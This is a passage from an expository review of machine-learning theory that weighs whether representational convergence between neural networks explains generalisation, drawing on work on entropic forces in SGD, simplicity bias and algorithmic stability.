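The researchers measured the alignment of two matrices by the correlation between their entries, so that proportional matrices score 1. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, where it reached 94% test accuracy. All six relations held well in its last two layers, which are fully connected. The scores passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising.

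A score of 0.7 can overstate how similar two matrices are. If both are nearly diagonal, most of their entries are close to zero, which raises the correlation. Two 100-by-100 diagonal matrices, with diagonal entries drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, would score about 0.75 on average (calculated here). Both covariances in the classifier's output layer ended up close to multiples of the identity matrix, and any two such matrices score nearly 1.

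The transformer experiment had better baselines. The model had 100 million weights and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each attention head (one of eight parallel components in each layer), the team compared the covariance of the outputs with that of the gradients. Their alignment was higher than the alignment between different heads or between a head's final and initial covariances. Random low-rank matrices of similar size had an alignment of only about 0.14.

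In a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled images, the relation between activations and gradients held well in the fully connected layers but less well in the convolutional ones. Ziyin and colleagues concede that both their hypotheses apply only to fully connected layers, which is a much narrower claim than "most hidden layers".

In small fully connected networks trained on synthetic data, later layers were better aligned than earlier ones, and once one layer was almost perfectly aligned, all later layers were too. Better-aligned layers also used fewer dimensions. Larger batches made alignment worse in the early layers but better in the late ones, while more weight decay always improved it. With little weight decay, the theory predicts that $H_b \propto Z_b$ and $G_a \propto Z_a$ should hold best, because the other matrices differ so much in size that training would take impractically long to align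 them. The experiments confirmed this prediction. This is probably the most persuasive evidence for the theory, since it concerns which relations fail first and not just whether trained matrices resemble each other.

However, two layers can both be canonical without having similar representations. $H$ and $G$ are averages over examples, so they don't show which example produced which activation. Suppose one network sorts animal pictures into ten equally common species, another sorts the same pictures into ten equally common background colours, and each gives every class its own direction. Both can have the same $H$, even though they group the pictures differently. The process the CRH describes may well make networks more alike, but it can't by itself explain why they represent the same inputs as similar.

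### From alignment to invariance

Ziyin and colleagues use invariance to connect the CRH to good predictions. A network should ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task, such as the lawn behind a dog it has to recognise. Suppose a small nudge to a hidden layer's activations along a direction $n$ leaves the loss on every example unchanged, to first order. Then every gradient is perpendicular to $n$, so $Gn = 0$. If $H \propto G$, then $Hn = 0$ as well, which means that the activations have no component along $n$. If the whole CRH holds, $Wn = 0$ too, and the layer has discarded everything that does not affect the loss.

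In this argument, "irrelevant" means irrelevant to the loss on the training examples. If a network has memorised its training pictures partly by their lawns, the loss depends on the lawns, and the proposition allows them to stay in the representation. The proof of the CRH also doesn't require the labels to be true, so a network that had memorised random labels could satisfy the CRH just as well if it met the same conditions. Discarding irrelevant directions would help on new data if the network already relied on the right features, but why it relies on them is what needs explaining. The researchers note that networks sometimes learn invertible functions, which discard nothing, and suggest that a preference for invariance requires some kind of simplicity bias.

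The link to generalisation is still a conjecture, because the paper never compares alignment with test error across networks. Test accuracy appears only as the 94% figure for ResNet-18 and as a reference line in plots of that network's alignment during training. An upward trend in both would be weak evidence, since training improves many things at once. The experiments with different batch sizes, widths and amounts of weight decay could have tested whether better-aligned networks generalise better, but the researchers report alignment and rank for them, not test error. In *How neural networks represent data*, an article for MIT's computer science laboratory, Conner-Simons (2025) reports that Tomaso Poggio, the paper's senior author, regards the effect of the different phases on performance as a question for future work.

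### A perfect Platonic theorem

The CRH describes one layer at a time, but the same group of researchers has also used noise to derive agreement between separate networks. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) proves the result, and *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains the proof at length.

Their model is an embedded deep linear network,

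$$f(x) = M_{\text{out}}\,W_D \cdots W_2W_1\,M_{\text{in}}\,x.$$

Training adjusts the $D$ weight matrices in the middle, while $M_{\text{in}}$ and $M_{\text{out}}$ are arbitrary invertible matrices that stay fixed and stand in for the rest of a larger network. The labels are $y = V^*x + \varepsilon$, where $V^*$ is an unknown matrix and $\varepsilon$ is random noise independent of the input. Each network may also receive its own view of the data, $Qx$ instead of $x$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. These views are a crude model of how pictures and captions can describe the same things.

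Any two such networks that are wide enough to express the target end up with the same representation in every hidden layer, apart from a rotation and a uniform change of scale. This holds whatever their depths, fixed matrices and views. Even the first layer of one network matches the last hidden layer of the other, so linear CKA would give every pair of layers a score of 1.

Fitting the data can't produce this agreement. The next layer can undo any invertible linear map $A$, so replacing the weights $W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$ with $AW_i$ and $W_{i+1}A^{-1}$ leaves the loss unchanged, which is called a symmetry of the loss. Infinitely many best-fitting networks therefore compute the same function, but almost none of them have matching representations, so something other than the loss must determine which one training reaches.

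### How noisy steps choose among equal solutions

Finite, noisy steps make that choice. If training followed the slope of the loss $L$ in infinitely small steps, it would trace a smooth path called gradient flow. A real step goes straight for a distance proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ and so departs slightly from the path. One can correct for most of the difference by pretending that training follows gradient flow on a modified loss instead,

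$$F = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert^2,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient on a single random batch. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang call the second term an entropy, by analogy with thermodynamics, and its pull on the weights an entropic force. (Ziyin and Chuang write the term without the factor of 1/4, but this makes no difference to their result, which concerns the limit of small $\eta$.) At the minimum of the loss the average gradient is zero, but the gradient on each batch is not, because the labels are noisy. The extra term therefore differs between solutions that fit equally well.

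Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, give an example simple enough to work out by hand. A network with two weights computes $f(x) = w_2w_1x$ and trains on labels equal to the input plus noise, so the best function is $f(x) = x$. Any pair with $w_2w_1 = 1$ computes it. If the input and the noise both have variance 1, the expected squared gradient for such a pair is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2 = 4\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

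This is 17 for the pair $(2, 1/2)$ and 8 for $(1, 1)$. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached the curve of perfect solutions, then drifted slowly along it to $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, the two points where the extra term is smallest. Gradient flow would have stopped where it first met the curve.

The same thing happens with matrices. If $A$ stretches a hidden layer by a factor $s$ in some direction, the gradient for the weights before the layer shrinks by the same factor in that direction, and the gradient for the weights after it grows by that factor. Their contribution to the extra term has the form $p/s^2 + qs^2$, which is smallest when the two parts are equal. Balancing every direction this way implies that $H \propto G$ in the hidden layer, which is one of the CRH's relations. The proof therefore also establishes that relation for this model, without the problematic assumptions of the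 general proof.

Two conditions now determine the layer: the network must compute the correct function, and its gradients must balance. Let $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ be the covariances of the inputs and the label noise, and write the singular value decomposition of the weighted target as $\Sigma_\varepsilon^{1/2}V^*\Sigma_x^{1/2} = USE^{\top}$. The representation is then

$$h(x) = c\,R\,S^{1/2}E^{\top}\Sigma_x^{-1/2}x,$$

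where $c$ is a number and $R$ is a rotation into the layer's units. The fixed matrices, the view $Q$ and the position of the layer have all dropped out. As Ziyin and Chuang point out, there is only one form to converge to in their model, so a single network can have it or lack it.

The canonical form still contains $\Sigma_\varepsilon$, the noise in the labels. Arditi and colleagues trained two-layer networks to copy a vector whose coordinates have different amounts of label noise. The modified loss predicts that the first layer should stretch each coordinate by the fourth root of its noise variance, and the trained networks closely matched this prediction. If one coordinate has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer stretches it twice as much, and the second layer undoes the stretching. So in this theory, the representations that networks share partly reflect errors in their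 labels, which have no bearing on the best function. The Platonic idea is very different, because it holds that networks share a model of reality.

The theorem describes the global minima of the modified loss, and Ziyin and Chuang suggest it may be possible to prove that SGD reaches them. The evidence that it does is experimental. *Neural Thermodynamics* describes two six-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of them on images scrambled by a random matrix. It reports that every pair of layers became perfectly aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with a nonlinear activation function, which the theorem doesn't cover. These runs used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, so they don't directly test a theorem about plain SGD. In pretrained vision transformers, the team found clear but imperfect alignment.

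### Six ways to break the agreement

Ziyin and Chuang list six departures from their assumptions that destroy perfect agreement:

| Departure | Why agreement fails |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | It balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients, so the representation depends on the network's view of the data |
| Gradient flow | It preserves certain differences between neighbouring layers, so the starting weights leave a permanent trace |
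| Transformed labels | They change the target and the noise that determine the canonical form |
| Saddle points and local minima | The network has not learned the whole target |
| Different information in the two datasets | Each network represents features that the other never sees |
| The edge of stability | Steps of a given size overshoot where the loss curves too sharply, and the canonical solution may lie in such a place |

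A footnote adds the condition that the prediction error must not depend on the input. In real image classification it surely does, because some images are harder to classify than others.

Weight decay is the hardest item on the list to fit with this view. With a small amount of weight decay and no gradient noise, the best solution spreads the work evenly over the layers, and each hidden layer keeps part of the arbitrary transformation $Q$. When *Neural Thermodynamics* compared small networks trained with different settings, the alignment between networks disappeared at large weight decay. In the CRH experiments, however, more weight decay always improved the alignment within a layer. The experiments used different tasks and depths, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that pushing layers towards one canonical form can make networks less aligned with each other.

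Another obstacle is that the model is a linear network, which *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* describes as equivalent to a single layer and perhaps too simple to explain alignment between practical models on real data. Ziyin and Chuang say that alignment between real models is weak so far, at around 0.2. They treat perfect agreement as the default and imperfect agreement as what needs explaining. But the theory allows six or seven ways for agreement to fail, so it is compatible with almost any score until someone calculates how much each one should lower it.

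### Equal test error without convergence

In this model, convergence cannot cause generalisation. The papers don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their set-up. The network computes the same function at every global minimum of the ordinary loss, so it makes the same predictions on new data. Its expected test error is the variance of the label noise, $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_\varepsilon$, whether or not it has the canonical representation.

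Networks that compute the same function can have very different representations. Suppose a hidden layer represents 100 independent features of equal variance. Stretching one feature tenfold and undoing the stretch in the next layer lowers the layer's linear CKA with the original from 1 to about 0.20 (calculated here from the definition), but leaves the test error unchanged. Similarly, networks trained by gradient flow or with vanishingly small weight decay need not converge on a common representation, but they still learn the correct function.

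The theorem assumes generalisation. Its proof requires the product of the weights to equal the true mapping exactly, which generally takes unlimited data when the labels are noisy. With a finite sample, each network would fit some of the noise in its own labels. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the degree to which linear networks' representations agree when the networks are trained on separate noisy datasets.

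Ziyin and Chuang come close to the same conclusion when they compare their mechanism with those of Huh and colleagues. They argue that neither capacity nor simplicity can explain convergence in their model, because all the solutions "parametrize the same input-output map". By the same reasoning, convergence can't explain why the map is a good one. They also caution that the model "may not be a good model to capture the generalization capability" of neural networks, though they think it captures the networks' learning dynamics rather well. An experiment in *Neural Thermodynamics* is consistent with this. As two small nonlinear networks trained, their growing alignment tracked the fall in the gradient-norm term much more closely than the fall in the loss. The experiment didn't compare alignment with test error.

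The best reply to this objection is that the result was inevitable in a model with only one best function. Real networks are nonlinear and have limited data, so many different functions fit their training sets. The noise that selects among weights could then also select among functions, and it might favour those that predict well. *Neural Thermodynamics* cites earlier simulations in which training on the modified loss gave similar generalisation to SGD, so the term that drives convergence in the linear model may help generalisation in other networks. Convergence could also affect later training even when it doesn't change current predictions, because networks with the same outputs but different representations can learn a new task differently.

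*Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana et al., 2026) shows that noise and symmetry can influence which function a network learns. It studies Langevin dynamics, in which the weights move down the slope of the loss while random noise pushes them equally in all directions. In the long run, a network is more likely to compute a function if more settings of its weights produce it. Symmetries often make the number of settings infinite, so the researchers add a small penalty on large weights. They then compare how fast the volume of settings for each function grows as they remove the penalty, to work out which functions have an advantage. In linear networks with full weight matrices, low-rank functions have the advantage, which should reduce test error if the true relationship is also low-rank.

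However, the effect isn't reliably helpful. In the simplest networks Portilheiro and colleagues study, where each input has its own chain of weights, the bias vanishes. In networks with units of the type $\max(0, z)$, the noise favours inactive units, and for some losses it eventually drives the network's output to zero, which they call heat death. The resulting network is simple but has learned nothing. They also concede that Langevin noise lacks the uneven structure that researchers think is important to the bias of SGD.

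Even if the reply is right, it supports a different hypothesis, in which noise has two separate effects. Noise would lower test error by favouring certain functions, and would make representations agree by favouring certain weights for each function. The second effect is absent when weight decay replaces gradient noise in the linear model, and its absence need not make the predictions any worse.

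## The view that a bias towards simple functions causes both

On the common-cause view, neural networks converge and generalise because they tend to compute simple functions. Simple functions predict well when the data have a simple structure. Separate networks converge because few simple functions fit the data, or because those functions take up most of the space of possible weights. Huh and colleagues count a simplicity bias among their three pressures towards convergence, but on the common-cause view this bias alone explains both convergence and generalisation, and convergence does not itself cause generalisation.

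The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers use stand-ins, such as how far a compression method can shrink the list of the function's outputs.

### Nine weights and sixteen functions

Much of the evidence for this bias comes from untrained networks. Researchers repeatedly draw the weights at random and record which function the network computes. The volume argument is that if simple functions dominate these samples, they must occupy most of the volume of weight space, so a training method that isn't too selective will usually end at one of them.

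It can be worked out exactly for a tiny network (all the figures in this example are calculated here). The network has two inputs, each +1 or −1, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds a constant, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. That makes nine adjustable numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The inputs have four combinations, so there are sixteen possible functions:

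| Kind of function | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 20.0% |
| Copies or reverses one input | 4 | 5.3% |
| Singles out one combination (AND, OR and variants) | 8 | 4.8% |
| Tests whether the inputs differ (XOR and its reverse) | 2 | 0.4% |

Each constant function is about 51 times as likely as XOR, whereas a uniform distribution would give every function a probability of 6.25%. The network is constant whenever the output unit's constant term outweighs its two weights, whatever the other six numbers are, but it computes XOR only if all three units are set correctly.

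Now suppose we keep only the random settings that make the network match a target function on three of the four combinations. If the target is constant, these networks are right about the fourth combination 81% of the time. If it copies one input, they are right 52% of the time, and if it is XOR, 8%. Averaged over all sixteen targets, the figure is exactly 50%, so the bias's gains on simple targets must be offset by losses on others.

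A bias towards simple functions makes networks agree whether or not the target is simple. Two of these networks, drawn independently, give the same answer for the fourth input combination 69% of the time when the target is constant and 86% of the time when it is XOR, although for XOR they are nearly always both wrong. So the bias alone can't be the common cause, because good predictions also require a target that is simple in the sense the bias favours.

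### Random weights in larger networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did the same thing with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3\times10^{38}$) functions, and the network can express almost all of them. If they were equally likely, the largest sample, of ten billion weight settings, would almost certainly not have produced any function twice. Instead, the frequencies followed Zipf's law. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(r\ln 2^{128})$, or roughly 1% for the most common one. The researchers extrapolated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

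All the common functions were simple by a compression measure. Probability also correlated with other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function. This fits a general bound for maps that are themselves simple to describe:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the approximate complexity of the function and $a$ and $b$ depend only on the map. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove that networks are biased. It shows that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple.

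They then turn the bias into a guarantee about test error. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random weights fit all $m$ training examples, and let $\epsilon$ be the average test error of the random networks that do. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

For example, take 10,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and $\delta = 0.05$. If every labelling is equally likely, $P(U)$ is $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound on the error is about 50%, no better than guessing. If the bias raises $P(U)$ to $2^{-1{,}000}$, which is still tiny, the bound falls to about 7% (calculated here). The formula has no term for whether two networks resemble each other. It applies to ordinary training only if SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly", an assumption the researchers state openly.

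A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't show that simplicity makes networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the earlier work, which two of them co-wrote, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, and they respond by varying the bias. In networks with the tanh activation function, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 random starts. Raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 made predictions much worse for simple targets. For very complex targets, the networks did badly with either setting.

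Even with the weakened bias, the team estimates that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough for random weights to produce mostly simple functions, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. In the networks with a standard deviation of 1, as complexity increased, the probability of each function fell about as fast as the number of functions rose, so random weights produced every level of complexity about equally often.

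This cancellation may also explain why a network's capacity matters so little. Mingard and colleagues discarded any function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the error of a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit the data. It made little difference to the strongly biased network, which rarely learned the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

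These results are the best evidence that simplicity bias affects test error, but they don't show that it makes networks converge. Even the strongly biased networks reached many different functions from different initialisations, as one might expect when $2^{64}$ functions fit the training data. A preference for simple functions reduces the number of likely outcomes, but many can remain likely.

### Guess and check

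If the volume argument is right, networks should generalise even when they are trained without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues tested this with "guess and check", which draws weights at random and keeps only the networks that make no training errors. They compared these networks with SGD-trained networks that had a similar loss after adjusting for the size of the weights, and found similar test errors. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that SGD's own bias is secondary.

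Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. Guess and check is too slow with large training sets. A classifier that labelled pictures by coin toss would label 16 pictures correctly about once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 pictures about once in four billion. So they used at most 32 training pictures and two classes at a time. In the main experiment, they collected 2,000 networks by each method, all of which perfectly classified 16 handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 7.

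Chiang and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1. With these weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. Large starting weights make a network very confident. Once it has classified every training picture correctly, its loss is close to zero, the gradients are tiny and SGD practically stops. The original experiment therefore compared random networks with networks that SGD had barely optimised.

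A weaker form of the volume argument still holds. Random networks that fit 16 pictures classified nearly 83% of new ones correctly without gradient descent, far above the 50% expected from guessing. But SGD cut the error rate from about 17% to under 4%. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already made no training errors, it nearly always improved their test accuracy. The best functions must therefore occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, yet SGD finds them.

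They also separated the effects of width and depth, using three architectures and pairs of classes from two image collections. For each method and training set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the training data, and they repeated the procedure on four sets of images.

| Change | Guess and check | SGD | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Accuracy about the same | Accuracy improves | A bias of SGD |
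| More layers | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls or stays level | A bias of the architecture |

Wider networks didn't have a larger share of weight settings that fit the data either, and deeper networks had a smaller one. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps random networks too, but adjusting the loss differently, based on how sharply the output changes with the input, reversed their result. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and 16 or 32 pictures is a very small training set for drawing conclusions about large models.

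Their finding about initial weights also raises the possibility that, in the tanh experiment, networks with a standard deviation of 8 did badly partly because SGD trains poorly from large weights, and not just because simple functions had become less probable. However, Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the functions SGD found from the random-weight probabilities and the difficulty of fitting the data, without modelling SGD. An earlier version of their paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), cites further evidence that SGD reaches each function about as often as random sampling would, "to first order". Two methods that match to first order could still differ substantially in accuracy. The Oxford group says it is asking why networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others, and random networks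 may answer only the first question.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) disputes the title of Chiang and colleagues' paper. Their result also held with a different loss function, but it disappeared with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. So the result depends on how the weights parameterise the functions, not on the loss. Random weights in an ordinary network give simple functions, and simple functions that fit the training data tend to generalise.

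### Small networks inside large ones

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, offer a theory of why a learner generalises when it picks uniformly from all the weight settings that fit the training data, which they call the "dumbest possible" rule. Suppose that a small network, with width $w$ and depth $d$, already explains the data. A larger network can reproduce it in a huge number of ways, because once a few of its weights compute the same function, most of the others barely affect the output. The settings that reproduce the small network fill far more volume than those that fit the training data but predict badly.

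For a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ trained on $n$ noiseless examples, the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong is, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For example, suppose ten units in each of three layers would suffice, but the network has 1,000 units in each of ten layers. The numerator is 300,000, while the network has about nine million weights. The guarantee thus depends partly on the smallest network that explains the data, even though the learner never looks for one. It still gets weaker as the network grows, so it gives no reason to expect a wider network to do better, and in the experiments of Peleg and Hein random networks didn't.

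Madhow and Wang extend the result to partly wrong labels. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the network has to fit every label, the error on the true function is at most about $W\epsilon$. For a network of width $W = 1{,}000$, this bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong (again leaving out constants and logarithms).

The theorem also implies some convergence, though the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. If two networks are each wrong on at most 5% of inputs, both must be right on at least 90%, so their outputs nearly agree there. The argument relies on the large network being able to contain the small one in many different ways, and it doesn't require two random networks to contain it in the same way. In this theory, the simplicity of the function is therefore enough for low test error, but not for similar hidden representations.

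### Deep learning as a search for programs

A more ambitious version of the common-cause view tries to fill this gap by describing deep learning as a search for simple programs. It is modelled on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent achieves something similar by building short procedures from reusable steps.

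The clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. It first memorised its training examples, and much later began to get new sums right. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that it represented the numbers as points on circles and added them as angles, using trigonometric identities. That procedure is much more compact than a table of sums. On this account, networks trained on random labels fail to generalise because no compact procedure fits those labels, so they learn something like a table.

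Generalisation and convergence would then both result from the search for short programs. A short program that explains the training data has probably captured the process that produced them, so it also works on new data. If only a few short programs explain the data, separate searches will often find the same one or closely related ones. Because a program includes intermediate steps, networks that run the same program should compute the same intermediate quantities, which could make their hidden layers similar as well as their outputs.

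The account leaves open why networks converge. Real problems may have few good solutions, or they may have many and gradient descent keeps leading to the same kind.

One difficulty is defining "short program". A trained network is a program, but all networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights. The account therefore has to refer to an effective program inside the network, which can be shorter than the whole because some units are inactive or redundant. There is no accepted definition of an effective program. Weights also vary continuously, so small steps can turn a network that runs one program into one that runs another, with no obvious point at which the program changes.

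Another objection is that test error depends only on the function a network computes, not on the program it uses. A complete table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 gives the same answers as the method with angles. It therefore seems enough to explain generalisation by saying that networks learn simple functions. The best reply is that networks with identical outputs can still differ in what they learn next, but this doesn't affect their present test error. Programs may therefore be needed only to explain convergence.

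A general bias towards simplicity also can't fully explain why networks generalise. If all networks had the same bias, architecture should matter little, and so should techniques such as adding altered copies of the training images. Yet the convolutional network of Zhang and colleagues generalised far better than their fully connected one, so some biases must be specific to images. Even when simplicity is measured by program length, it depends on the programming language, so it has to be defined in terms that suit both the network and the world.

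Finally, gradient descent can't find every short program. Pseudorandom functions have short descriptions, but cryptographers believe that no efficient method can predict their outputs from examples. Solomonoff induction would learn one from fairly little data, whereas ordinary training would almost certainly fail. Simplicity is therefore at best one condition for learning, because gradient descent must also be able to reach the program in small steps.

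### Simplicity as volume

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, offers a measure of simplicity that doesn't require a list of programs. Near a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss, the volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum falls roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient, and a solution with a smaller $\lambda$ counts as simpler because more of the nearby settings have almost the same loss.

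For instance, suppose a network has a single weight and computes $f(x) = w^2x$, with inputs of variance 1. If the target is zero, the expected squared error is $w^4$, which is below 0.0001 for weights between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval of length 0.2. If the target is $x$, the error is $(w^2-1)^2$, which is below 0.0001 in two short intervals around 1 and −1, with a total length of about 0.02. The learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2, so the zero function is simpler for this network.

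In a model where each of $k$ weights has its own separate effect on the output, $\lambda$ is $k/2$. Redundant weights and inactive units make $\lambda$ smaller, so a network can be much simpler than its size suggests. For a Bayesian learner whose model can express the truth, the expected excess error on $n$ examples is about $\lambda/n$. This connects simplicity to generalisation without comparing networks. However, the result concerns averages over all weight settings, while SGD follows a single path through them, so $\lambda$ may not determine what SGD learns.

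### Holding simplicity fixed

Changing convergence while keeping simplicity the same would distinguish the common-cause view from the direct causal view. Test error should change if convergence causes generalisation, but not if simplicity causes both.

The seven-input Boolean networks would be good for trying this (a suggestion made here, not in the papers). Researchers could train pairs of networks with an extra loss term that pulls their hidden representations together or pushes them apart. Both networks in a pair should have the same training examples, since a network trained on more could pass information about the test set to its partner. Researchers could then compare only networks whose learned functions are equally complex, which is feasible because they can list all of each function's 128 outputs.

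The comparison has to be between different functions of equal complexity, because networks that compute the same function have the same test error. Even then, a change in test error would not be conclusive, since the extra term might change some aspect of the function that the complexity measure does not capture. The result would be more convincing if it held for several measures, including the learning coefficient.

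The tanh experiment changed the simplicity bias, and test error changed too. The common-cause view predicts this, but it would also happen if the bias made networks converge and convergence then made them generalise. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to make the representations of networks with a strong simplicity bias less similar and see whether the networks' predictions got worse.

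## When agreement between networks implies low test error

Whether agreement between separately trained networks implies low test error is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on which training runs we compare and what the networks agree about. We start with outputs because they are an easier case than hidden representations.

### Agreement removes variance but not bias

Suppose a network has to predict a number $y = f^*(x) + \text{noise}$, where $f^*$ is the best possible function and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The trained network's output $f(x)$ is partly random, because it depends on the sample of training data and on the seed. If $\bar f(x)$ is the average output over all possible runs, the expected squared error on new data is

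$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2 = (\bar f-f^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(f-\bar f)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Expected squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and the noise. For two independent runs $f$ and $f'$, the average of $(f-f')^2$ is twice the variance. Comparing runs therefore measures the variance and gives no information about the bias.

Making networks agree lowers their average squared error only if it doesn't move their average prediction too far from the truth. Suppose the right answer is 10 and five networks all predict 7. Each has a squared error of 9. Another five networks predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. They disagree, but their average squared error is 8. Averaging the second group's predictions gives the right answer, while averaging the first group's still gives 7.

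*The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) splits the variance further into parts due to the training data, the starting weights, and their interaction. Kornblith and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared networks that differed only in the seed. Such a comparison misses the part due to the data, so even perfect agreement between seeds would not rule out test error from that part or from bias.

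The more of the test error is variance, the more agreement between networks could reduce it. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated bias and variance by training convolutional networks on separate halves of a set of 50,000 images. As the networks got wider, the bias fell steadily, while the variance rose to a peak and then fell. The variance was small compared with the bias at every width, so most of the error would have remained even if all the networks had agreed. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) found that both bias and variance fell with width in networks with one hidden layer.

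According to *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), the starting weights are the main source of variance when a network has more weights than training examples and the labels contain little noise. In that case, agreement between networks trained from different seeds would remove most of the variance. But averaging the outputs of many such networks removes the same variance, even if their representations don't converge.

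### Algorithmic stability

A stronger result comes from comparing networks trained on slightly different data. Let $A(S)$ be the network that a training method $A$ produces from a set $S$ of $n$ examples, and let $\ell(A(S), z)$ be its loss on an example $z$. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call the method $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_A\,\ell(A(S),z) - \mathbb{E}_A\,\ell(A(S'),z)\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

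for every example $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The average $\mathbb{E}_A$ is over the method's own randomness, such as the seed. If a method is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable, its expected training loss and expected test loss differ by at most $\epsilon$.

For the proof, let $S$ be a training set, let $z'$ be an extra example drawn from the same source, and let $S^i$ be $S$ with its $i$-th example replaced by $z'$. The network trained on $S$ was not trained on $z'$, so its expected loss on $z'$ is the expected test loss. For the network trained on $S^i$, the expected loss on $z'$ is the expected training loss, because $z'$ is as typical a training example as the one it replaced. $S$ and $S^i$ differ in one example, so by stability these two expected losses differ by at most $\epsilon$.

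Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), whose *Stability and Generalization* introduced uniform stability, state the middle step as an exact equation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(A(S),z') - \ell(A(S^i),z')\right].$$

The expected generalisation gap is therefore a disagreement between two networks on an example that only one of them was trained on. Agreement of this kind is the same thing as a small gap, so this is the strongest sense in which convergence yields generalisation. But for the same reason, the equation explains little until someone shows why training is stable.

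Bousquet and Elisseeff also give a bound for a single training set. Let $\beta$ be the most that removing one training example can change the loss on any point. If the loss is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2\beta + (4n\beta+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1/n$, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 0.06. With $\beta = 1/\sqrt n = 0.01$, the bound is about 4.9, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1 (both figures calculated here). *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) points out that many common settings are in this useless range. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) improved how the bound depends on the number of examples.

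### Why gradient descent can be stable

Hardt and colleagues explain why SGD can be stable. Suppose two runs use the same seed on training sets that differ in one example. The runs are identical until they first reach that example, which usually takes many steps if the training set is large. After that, each step can increase the distance between their weights by only a limited factor, plus a small amount whenever the differing example comes up again.

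For a neural network, their bound requires the step size to shrink at least as fast as $c/t$, where $t$ counts the steps. After $T$ steps, leaving out constants,

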